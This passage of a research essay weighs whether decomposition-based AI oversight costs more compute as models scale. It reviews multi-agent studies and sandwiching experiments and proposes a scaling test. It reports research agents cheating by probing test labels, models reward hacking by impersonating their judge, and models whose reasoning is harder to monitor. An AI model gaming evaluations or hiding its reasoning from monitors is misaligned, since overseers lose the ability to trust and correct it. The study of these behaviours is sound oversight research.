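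The competitiveness penalty in these cases depends on how the search would have changed if supervisors had approved each step of the model's reasoning as it worked. The model might have found the same proof with a little more computation, or it might never have tried the idea that succeeded.

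## Splitting a task among several model calls

Supervisors could approve work as it happens if the finished system split its tasks among separate model calls. Iterated amplification, by contrast, discards the decomposition after training. Habryka asked Christiano for examples of systems that keep it in 2023, and researchers have since compared many such systems with single models. Scale here means the capability of the models that do the work.

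These comparisons measure performance, not oversight. Nobody approved the pieces while the systems ran, and the researchers mostly used general-purpose models without training them end to end on the task. When a divided system beats a single model, the result shows that dividing the task can improve performance, but not whether it still would if every piece had to be small and clear enough for a person to judge.

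### Teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single language model agent with four kinds of team:

- *Independent*: the agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- *Centralized*: a coordinator divides the work among other agents and combines what they find.
- *Decentralized*: the agents debate as equals over several rounds.
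- *Hybrid*: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also talk to one another.

The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools and, on average, the same number of reasoning tokens, so a team could not score higher just by using more tokens.

| Benchmark | Success of a single agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
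|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

Over all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%, so the differences between tasks matter far more than any general effect of teamwork. In financial analysis, one agent could study news about regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, without waiting for each other. The Minecraft tasks required steps in a strict order. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup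 was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb: adding agents reduces performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this capability saturation. The costs of coordination remain, but there is less left to gain. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

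0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero when P is 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold is less precise than it sounds. The model explains only 37% of the variation in performance on held-out data (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), although it picks the best arrangement in 87% of held-out configurations. The margin of error on the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 0.236 is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for the similarity between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues consider saturation their most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remains significant in that analysis. But that result only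 shows that every arrangement tends to do better where a single agent does well, and doesn't show how much a team adds.

The benchmark results also show that one threshold is too simple. Single agents had almost the same success rate in web research, command-line tasks and financial analysis, but the best team's gains were 9%, 2% and 81%, respectively. Office tasks had the highest single-agent success rate, and one kind of team still improved on it. Whether a task divides naturally seems to matter at least as much as how well a single agent already does it.

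### Gains that shrink as models improve

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied saturation by changing the model while keeping the task the same. They reran published multi-agent systems, whose designers had used ChatGPT, with a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Test | Model | Single agent | Team | Share of errors the team removed |
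|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | ChatGPT | 67.0% | 87.7% | 63% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.2% | 93.2% | 31% |
| MBPP (programming) | ChatGPT | 52.2% | 68.2% | 33% |
| MBPP (programming) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6% | 80.8% | 6% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | ChatGPT | 77% | 85% | 35% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.8% | 94.6% | 13% |

The team's gain fell both in percentage points and as a share of errors removed, so the limited room for improvement near 100% accuracy can't be the whole explanation. However, a strong model's remaining errors may come from faulty or unusually hard questions that no arrangement would get right. The designers had also built these teams around ChatGPT's weaknesses.

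Across nine datasets, teams of newer models still wrote between 2 and 22 times as many tokens as single agents. When a team writes five times as much for one extra percentage point, the compute ratio T for use is probably above 1, because a single agent could make several attempts with the same computation.

Some of the failures came from combining the pieces, as in OpenAI's recursive book summaries. In one mathematics debate, a solver found the correct answer, 55, but the summary passed to the next round left it out, and the solver then settled on 28. In programming, analysts and testers sometimes raised so many unlikely cases that the agent writing the code failed at the original task.

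### A test in customer service

The 45% rule came from tasks that agents do without a user. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) tested it on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Another model played the customer and revealed information as the conversation went on. In the multi-agent team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent carried out the orchestrator's orders, and an adviser answered questions about company policy.

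The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and service that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored an average of 28 percentage points lower. The rule predicts that a team should help when a single agent scores below 45%, but in the two combinations where single agents were clearly below that level, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

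A flaw in the team's design makes these results hard to generalise. The orchestrator had no access to the descriptions of the database agent's tools, so its orders often named tools that didn't exist or gave the wrong details. The database agent carried out only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change records exactly as written, while Yang and Shi's plan required 90%. Giving the orchestrator the descriptions raised the figure to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment.

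The team also ran out of tokens. Yang and Shi limited it to four times the number a single agent used in a fairly long conversation, and conversations that hit this limit accounted for 74% of the average loss. Without the limit, the team matched the single agent in one of the two low-scoring combinations, but used 5.5 times as many tokens. In the other, it still lost by 10 points.

Yang and Shi also gave one agent the same routine of planning and reviewing, under the same limit, but kept all the work in a single context. In one of the low-scoring combinations, this agent succeeded 36% of the time, the ordinary single agent 34%, and the team 12%. Planning did no harm there, so the team's lower success rate came from dividing the work or from the missing tool descriptions. The experiment can't separate the two. A human supervisor could make a similar mistake by splitting a task without knowing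 what each worker needs to be told.

### Stronger models or easier tests?

The journal version of Kim and colleagues' study is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The title describes what happens on a fixed test, but a single agent's score can rise either because the model is stronger or because the task is easier, and only the stronger model is an effect of scale.

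Yang and Shi's results show how easily a hard set of cases can be mistaken for a weak model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite succeeded on 34% of the telephone company's cases, which would make it weak by the 45% rule. But it averaged 78% on the other two services, which suggests that the model was fairly strong and the telephone company's cases were hard.

The gains can also return when tasks are harder. Gao and colleagues found that teams consistently beat single agents on AIME, the hardest of their mathematics tests, although the teams wrote 11 times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues later tested three models that scored higher on a general capability index than any of their original nine, and all three did better in a team on web research, which is still difficult.

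| Model | Single agent | Best team | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 41.2% |

Choosing the best of four teams after the fact somewhat exaggerates these gains, since chance will favour one of them. But the gains show no sign of disappearing above some absolute level of capability. Saturation seems to depend more on how hard the task is for the model. This fits the earlier distinction between a fixed set of problems and the hardest problems that models can solve at a given time.

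A statistical trap can also create a false decline. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's, so if the single agent happens to score 5 points too high, the gain looks 5 points too small. Lucky scores then appear together with small gains even when a team adds the same amount everywhere. Yang and Shi prove that a line fitted to such data has, on average in large samples, a slope of

λβ − (1 − λ),

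where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences. If there is no true decline and λ is 0.8, the fitted slope is −0.2, so the gain appears to fall by 2 points for every 10 points of single-agent success.

This matters most for small tests. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration to check the 45% rule on software engineering and command-line tasks. In 15 of 16 cases, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would help. When Yang and Shi simulated a check of this size, a 45% rule was right 60% of the time even if the gain did not depend on the single agent's success, and 74% of the time if the gain fell by 3 points for every 10-point rise in that success, so 15 out of 16 would be unusual in either case.

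To avoid this problem in their own study, Yang and Shi measured each model's capability by its scores on the *other* two services. The estimated slope was −0.41, with an uncertainty range from −1.51 to 0.68, so their experiment can't show whether a team's loss grows, shrinks, or stays the same as models become stronger.

### Where fixed pipelines lost

The programming contests of 2024 offer an example that closely resembles Sutton's history. OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a competition for school students. Its researchers had designed a pipeline around the model, which OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes:

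1. Split each problem into the subtasks in the contest's scoring guide.
2. Have the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Have the model write test inputs, and group together programs that give the same outputs.
4. Rank the groups using test results and a learned score.
5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The system scored 213 points out of 600. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned about 156, so the selection strategy added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a model with more reinforcement learning. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each whole problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. o3 scored 396, above the threshold for a gold medal.

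The newer model learned part of the strategy by itself. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program and used the results to check a faster one. People had designed similar checks into o1-ioi, but end-to-end training made them unnecessary for reaching gold.

A stronger model without human structure beat a weaker one with it. OpenAI did not report a score for o3 *with* the hand-designed pipeline, so the comparison can't show that the pipeline would have held it back. Hand-designed selection remained useful elsewhere. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined large-scale sampling with grouping, ranking and a fixed order of submission. With this pipeline, gpt-oss-120b became the first open-weight (publicly downloadable) model to reach gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems.

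*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compared a fixed workflow with no workflow more directly, though less formally. It described a team of nine Claude agents doing AI research. They had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, and recover as much as possible of the performance that correct labels would have produced. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% after a week of tuning existing methods, and the agents recovered 97% in five days.

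During development, Wen and colleagues tried making the agents follow a fixed sequence: propose an idea, plan, write code, run a quick check, train the model in full and analyse the results. This worked worse than giving them no sequence. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, the sequence led the agents through planning and into full training. Without the sequence, they ran a small experiment first and continued only if the assumption held. The researchers call these findings preliminary and did not confirm them at full scale.

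Some human structure did help the team of nine agents, which improved faster and reached a better final result when each agent started from a different broad research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own predictions. But the results were much worse when Claude drew up a long list of specific ideas in advance. Many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice, and because the agents had already committed to them, they could not use what they learned along the way.

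The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, such as working out correct test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Agents without a set workflow could therefore score higher partly because they have more room to cheat. To reduce this risk, Wen and colleagues ran their main experiments on the data where such cheating was hardest.

### Where splitting the task won

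Decomposition is useful for very long inputs because a model can read only so much text at once and often becomes less accurate well before that limit. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the input outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. At first the model sees little more than the input's length and a short extract. It then writes code to search the text, split it and send pieces to further model calls, and it can write more code to combine their answers.

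The results with GPT-5 include a version that could write code but couldn't make further calls, which helps separate the effect of writing code from that of making further calls. Where further calls were allowed, GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, handled them. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | With code only | With code and further calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
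| Research across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Combining facts from a whole list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Combining facts about pairs in a list | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

For code and documents, most of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the model. GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they did not fit in its context window. Splitting the work among calls made a clearer difference on the lists, where almost every entry affects the answer, but the average price of a question about pairs rose from $0.16 for GPT-5 alone to $0.33.

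Further calls helped a weaker model less consistently. With Qwen3-Coder, the calls raised the score on whole lists from 43.5 to 48.0, but lowered it from 66.0 to 56.0 on code and from 46.0 to 44.7 on documents. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, struggled to use the system until the researchers trained it on 1,000 examples of Qwen3-Coder doing so. Its performance then improved by a median of 28% across the four tasks. The case for a shrinking penalty depends on better models being better at dividing tasks, and these results support that premise. But they cover only a few models from two developers, and the single models had no comparable training on long inputs.

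Decomposition can also make up for unreliable steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1), so a model that gets 1% of moves wrong would make about 10,000 mistakes.

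Their system gives each move to separate model calls that see only what they need for that move. Calls keep voting until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, and the system discards badly formatted responses because they are more likely to contain other mistakes. If each call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls agree on the same wrong move, the vote picks the right move with probability

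p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

When *p* is 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without a mistake, and found that fairly small models with no special training in reasoning were good enough.

The calculation assumes that the calls don't share a blind spot. The puzzle is also unusually well suited to decomposition, because a correct solution is just a sequence of correct moves, and a short computer program can solve it without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance and left open how a system could divide a task well on its own.

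### Who chose the pieces

For oversight, it matters who divided the task and whether a person could judge the result.

| System | Who chose the division | Could a person check a piece? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis team | A coordinating model, within the researchers' layout | Usually, by comparing it with the source documents |
| Programming contest pipeline | Contest organisers and researchers | One program, with effort, but not 10,000 per subtask |
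| Fixed research workflow | Researchers | Often, since each stage produces a plan, code or results |
| Recursive calls on long inputs | The model, for each new input | Usually, but there may be too many pieces |
| Towers of Hanoi | Researchers | Yes, at a glance, but there are a million moves |

Dividing the task by hand worked best in the puzzle, where the rules already determine the steps. In open-ended research, the fixed workflow was easy to follow but hindered the work. In the recursive system, the model chooses how to divide the task, and a person can still inspect the division because the plan is a program and each call has a definite question and answer. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes a later version with the same arrangement, in which the instructions supply functions for making further calls and the model writes the code that uses them.

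But a supervisor could read only a small sample, since comparing every pair in a list of 1,000 entries takes almost 500,000 comparisons. The supervisor would also have to check the program itself, because if it leaves out part of the text when dividing it, the final answer can be wrong even when every piece is correct.

A person who divides work for a much more capable AI is a weak coordinator of strong workers. Kim and colleagues tested this arrangement on web research, using AI coordinators. When GPT-5 nano directed GPT-5, accuracy was 21%, compared with 34% when GPT-5 did both jobs. When Gemini 2.0 Flash directed Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 23%, compared with 37%. In both cases, the weaker coordinator reduced accuracy by more than a third. An older Claude model directing a newer one scored 42%, but the paper gives both 43% and 32% for the newer model doing both jobs, so this could be a one-point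 loss or a ten-point gain.

Weak workers under a strong coordinator did even worse in all three families. This suggests that a limited supervisor can still get useful work from stronger models, but may lose much of what they could do. The experiment tests only one gap in ability per family, so it can't show whether that loss grows as the workers improve and the coordinator stays the same.

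## A test that would tell the outcomes apart

To find out how the penalty changes with scale, meaning the total computation used in training, researchers would have to train decomposed and end-to-end systems at several sizes on the same tasks, then compare how much computation each needs to reach the same performance. The experiment would be expensive, but it could use existing methods.

### Scoring work that the overseer cannot check

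Developers want decomposition for tasks whose answers nobody knows, but researchers can't score a system without knowing the answers. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The experts train a reference model. The less capable group then tries to match it, for example by supervising a programming model without knowing how to code. Cotra suggests that the group could break the problem down and share it among many people.

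In a reply to a comment, Cotra agreed that the second group's training should include no data from the experts. Under the original proposal, researchers should also show that a model 10 or 100 times bigger would not need much more human work, which is close to asking whether the penalty grows.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version, run at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model. In the reading test, they had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words.

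| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

These results were encouraging, but participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer could do. The researchers also excluded one unusually strong participant from each group of five and did not train the model on anyone's judgements.

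In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on the exam questions when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Much of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That advantage shrinks as models learn what the participants know. In two new studies, Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from the simple forms of oversight they tested. Any test of oversight should therefore include a baseline in which people accept whatever the model says.

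Experts are less involved in later work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a strong model, and an expert who took no part in the process judges how well the final document matches what the non-experts wanted.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports the closest published experiment to the one needed here. Google DeepMind researchers trained the same model on mathematics problems in three ways. Its peak accuracy was 77.3% when they rewarded correct answers, 72.6% when a weaker model judged the answers, and 74.7% when the judge also read a critic's objections. Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training without the true answers. But the researchers trained only one size of model and did not divide the problems into subtasks.

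### Four ways to train the same model

A fuller test would have four arms, or groups of systems to compare.

| Arm | Who divides the task | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| End to end, true answers | Nobody | A correct final answer |
| End to end, judged | Nobody | A final answer that the overseer accepts |
| Human-written decomposition | People, in advance | Pieces that the overseer accepts |
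| Model-chosen decomposition | The model, for each problem | A division and pieces that the overseer accepts |

Only the first arm learns from the true answers. The researchers use them to score all four.

Comparing the first two arms measures the loss from training without true answers, and comparing the second arm with the decomposed ones measures the effect of dividing the work. A test with only two systems could mix these together. No developer has true answers to train on for a transit plan, so the second, judged arm is the realistic competitor. The first arm becomes the competitor if skills learned on checkable problems carry over to tasks like this.

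The test needs separate arms for human-written and model-chosen decompositions, because Sutton's argument applies most directly to human-written ones, while the case for a shrinking penalty depends on models getting better at choosing their own. If T, the compute ratio, rises only in the human-written arm, developers could solve the problem by letting the model divide the work. If T rises in both arms, the more likely cause is the requirement that every piece be small enough to judge. Both arms need the same limit on the size of a piece, because otherwise the model could put the whole problem into one.

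A rigid format alone can also harm a model's performance. In the DeepMind experiment, asking the model to write its solutions in numbered steps of limited length lowered its peak accuracy, and its performance then fell quickly. The judge still gave one verdict on the final answer, so this did not test decomposition, but a human-written plan could do similar harm.

All four arms should start from the same base models, so that effects of differences in data or design aren't mistaken for effects of decomposition. Even a rough trend requires at least four sizes covering a thousandfold range of computation. Canale recommends at least five sizes over a hundredfold range. The decomposed arms also need a model larger than any in the end-to-end arms. If T is 4 at the top of the range, a decomposed system needs four times the computation to match the largest end-to-end one. Without that larger model,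 the researchers would have to extrapolate T at the top of the range, which is the value that matters most.

### What to hold fixed and what to count

Engels and colleagues found that the success of oversight depends on the abilities of both the overseer and the system it oversees, so the researchers should set one standard for every size. Otherwise a decomposed system could seem competitive only because its overseer was missing more mistakes. For example, they could plant errors in the work and require the overseer to catch 90% of them. Canale recommends planted failures for this kind of check, but warns that they may be easier to find than natural ones.

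Some systems may never meet the standard, no matter how many resources they use. T is then infinite at that size, and dropping the result from the analysis would hide this limit. An overseer might also meet the standard for small pieces but not for whole answers, and decomposition is supposed to help in such cases.

The researchers could meet the standard either by keeping the same overseer throughout or by giving the overseer an AI assistant that grows with the model. The difference between the slopes under these two options would show how much of the trend comes from the overseer. Canale proposes a similar comparison between fixed and growing evaluators.

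The count of computation should include everything used for the base model, its further training, and the training and running of the overseer's assistants. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) shows how much a partial count can leave out. With a model of 8 billion parameters, checking solutions with a verifier took 8 times as much computation as majority voting to reach the same accuracy. The verifier eventually did 3.8% better than the best vote, but it used 128 times the computation.

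Wasteful oversight would also inflate T. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy, so if the test included them, unnecessary computation might be attributed to decomposition. The hours people work and the computation needed to run the finished system should appear as separate figures.

The problems have to get harder as the models improve, so that neither system gets close to 100%. For each size, the researchers could choose problems that the end-to-end model solves about half the time, then find the decomposed system that does equally well on them. They should choose the problems using a separate trial run, so that luck doesn't influence the choice. They should also keep one fixed set of problems throughout, to show whether the penalty shrinks on old problems but persists on new ones.

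### What each prediction implies

The researchers would plot T against the end-to-end system's computation, with both axes logarithmic, and fit a curve for each decomposed arm.

| Prediction | Expected curve | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty grows | Rises throughout, and steepens if there is a ceiling | A flat or falling curve |
| The penalty shrinks | Falls, on new hard problems as well as old ones | A flat or rising curve on the new problems |
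| The penalty falls and then rises | Falls while models are worse than the best people, and rises once they are better | The same direction on both sides of human level |

A flat line would mean a constant offset, which none of the three predicts. The researchers should decide in advance, as Canale did, how small a slope counts as flat. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, T grows by 23% at a slope of 0.03 and doubles at a slope of 0.1.

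The second and third predictions both imply a falling line while models are worse than people, so only tasks on which models outperform the best people can tell them apart. Knowing more than the overseer is not enough: someone with five minutes to read a long story knows less about it than the model, but human text still contains the methods of people who read well.

Once models are better than the best people, no expert can supply a reference model, so the answers would have to come from sources such as formal proof checkers, software tests, withheld laboratory results, or events that happen after training. Cotra starts by assuming that techniques that work in sandwiching experiments will probably keep working when models become slightly better than the best people. A test can't rely on that assumption, because the third prediction is that the cost of these techniques changes direction at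 about this point.

These sources limit which fields the test can cover, and they skew towards fields where answers can be checked, which is where developers need decomposition least. But a model may be better than people at programming and worse at forecasting. Researchers could compare T across such tasks to look for the turning point, without waiting for models to surpass people at everything.

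### How precise the answer would be

Suppose the researchers obtained the following ratios. The numbers are invented.

| Relative computation | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4 |

The best-fitting line through the logarithms has a slope of 0.10, so T grows by about 26% for every tenfold increase in computation. Now suppose each ratio has a standard error of 25%, or about 0.097 on the logarithmic scale. The standard error of the slope is

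0.097 / √5 = 0.043,

where 5 is the sum of the squared distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 from their average. The 95% interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.043, or about 0.02 to 0.19. The penalty is probably growing, but its growth could be almost negligible or more than 50% for each tenfold increase.

The uncertainty is much larger outside the measured range. After another thousandfold increase, T could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 14 if the last ratio is exactly 4. Allowing for errors in the line's height as well as its slope widens the range to 3.3–20.

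Even this is optimistic, because the multiplier of 1.96 applies only if the researchers already know the size of their errors, perhaps from repeating each training run many times. If they have to estimate it from how far four points lie from the line, the multiplier rises to 4.3, following the method Canale uses. The interval then runs from −0.09 to 0.29, so they can't tell whether the penalty grows or shrinks. With the same errors, the interval would just exclude zero if they tested seven sizes over the same range. Four sizes would be enough if they cut the errors to 10%. Detecting a fall followed by a rise would take even more sizes or smaller errors, since the researchers would need a reliable slope on each side of the turning point.

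### How the test could mislead

Comparing decomposition with a weak end-to-end system would understate how much performance decomposition loses. Each arm should get the same tuning budget, and the end-to-end systems should be allowed to use their computation for several attempts and a vote if that works best.

The opposite error is to compare a trained end-to-end system with a decomposed one that has only been prompted. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check claims by asking itself a series of questions. At both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, it outperformed eight methods that only prompt a model to divide the claim. An experiment that used one of those methods as its decomposed system would count the lack of training as part of the penalty.

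Measurements over a short range of computation can miss a later upward bend in the curve, as Canale's theorem shows. Results from the start of a run can also distort the fit, and Khatri and colleagues generally leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time for each run. A curve that fits the data well can still forecast poorly, as the curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* showed.

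Reward hacking would inflate the end-to-end scores and exaggerate how much performance is lost to decomposition. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with an ordinary AI judge earned more and more reward from that judge, while a more trusted judge gave them less. The DeepMind researchers saw how this can happen when they trained a model without a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

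Scoring every arm on the hidden answers removes much of this problem, but the answers can still affect the results through the choice of when to stop training. Models trained with a judge often improve and then deteriorate, and researchers need the true answers to find the best score. The figures of 72.6% and 74.7% are such peaks. A developer without the answers would not know when to stop, and the model trained without a critic lost much more accuracy after its peak. The researchers should choose the stopping point by a rule that doesn't use the answers.

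### Signs that outsiders could watch

Only a few developers could afford this test on the largest models, and they might not publish the results. Their choices can still provide some evidence, most clearly if they move to reasoning without words. That would suggest that the drawbacks of readable reasoning had come to outweigh its benefits.

Small experiments have already found that models can use fewer tokens when they reason in vectors instead of words. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes one such model, Coconut. On one logic test, it matched the 98.8% accuracy of a model that reasons in words, with about a tenth of the tokens.

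In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the technique as "recurrent depth", in which a model passes its signals through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if true.

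OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was still committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the same scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. Redwood Research notes that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. The cause is unclear, though public evidence is consistent with a change in design.

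If the reports are right, a leading developer gave up some readability for performance, which fits the prediction of a growing penalty. But one model can't show a trend, and readable reasoning is only part of what decomposition requires. The evidence would be stronger if several developers made the same change and gained more from it with each generation. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives six reasons to expect such a change, including the growing importance of post-training, and seven to doubt it.

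Developers could make this easier to follow by publishing a measure that Redwood Research calls NLS depth. It is the longest chain of calculations a model can perform without passing through text. For a standard transformer it is roughly

layers × (4 log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text length of about a million tokens would have a depth of 9,300. Passing signals through all the layers twice would double it. No open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, so a much higher figure would be a warning. Developers can calculate it before training begins, but it doesn't show whether later training has made the written reasoning harder to understand.

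Outsiders can also test how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff had models answer questions immediately. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The time people need for questions that frontier models get right half the time has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. If it keeps rising, supervisors will see less of how models reach their answers, even if developers keep models reasoning in words. But the trend measures what models could do without written reasoning, so it doesn't show how much performance they would lose by working in steps.

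In the other direction, if a developer chose decomposition-based oversight for its strongest commercial model while competing for customers, that would be good evidence that the penalty was tolerable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using methods such as debate or iterated amplification in production. This absence is harder to interpret, because companies may find these methods too expensive, not need them yet, or use them without saying so.
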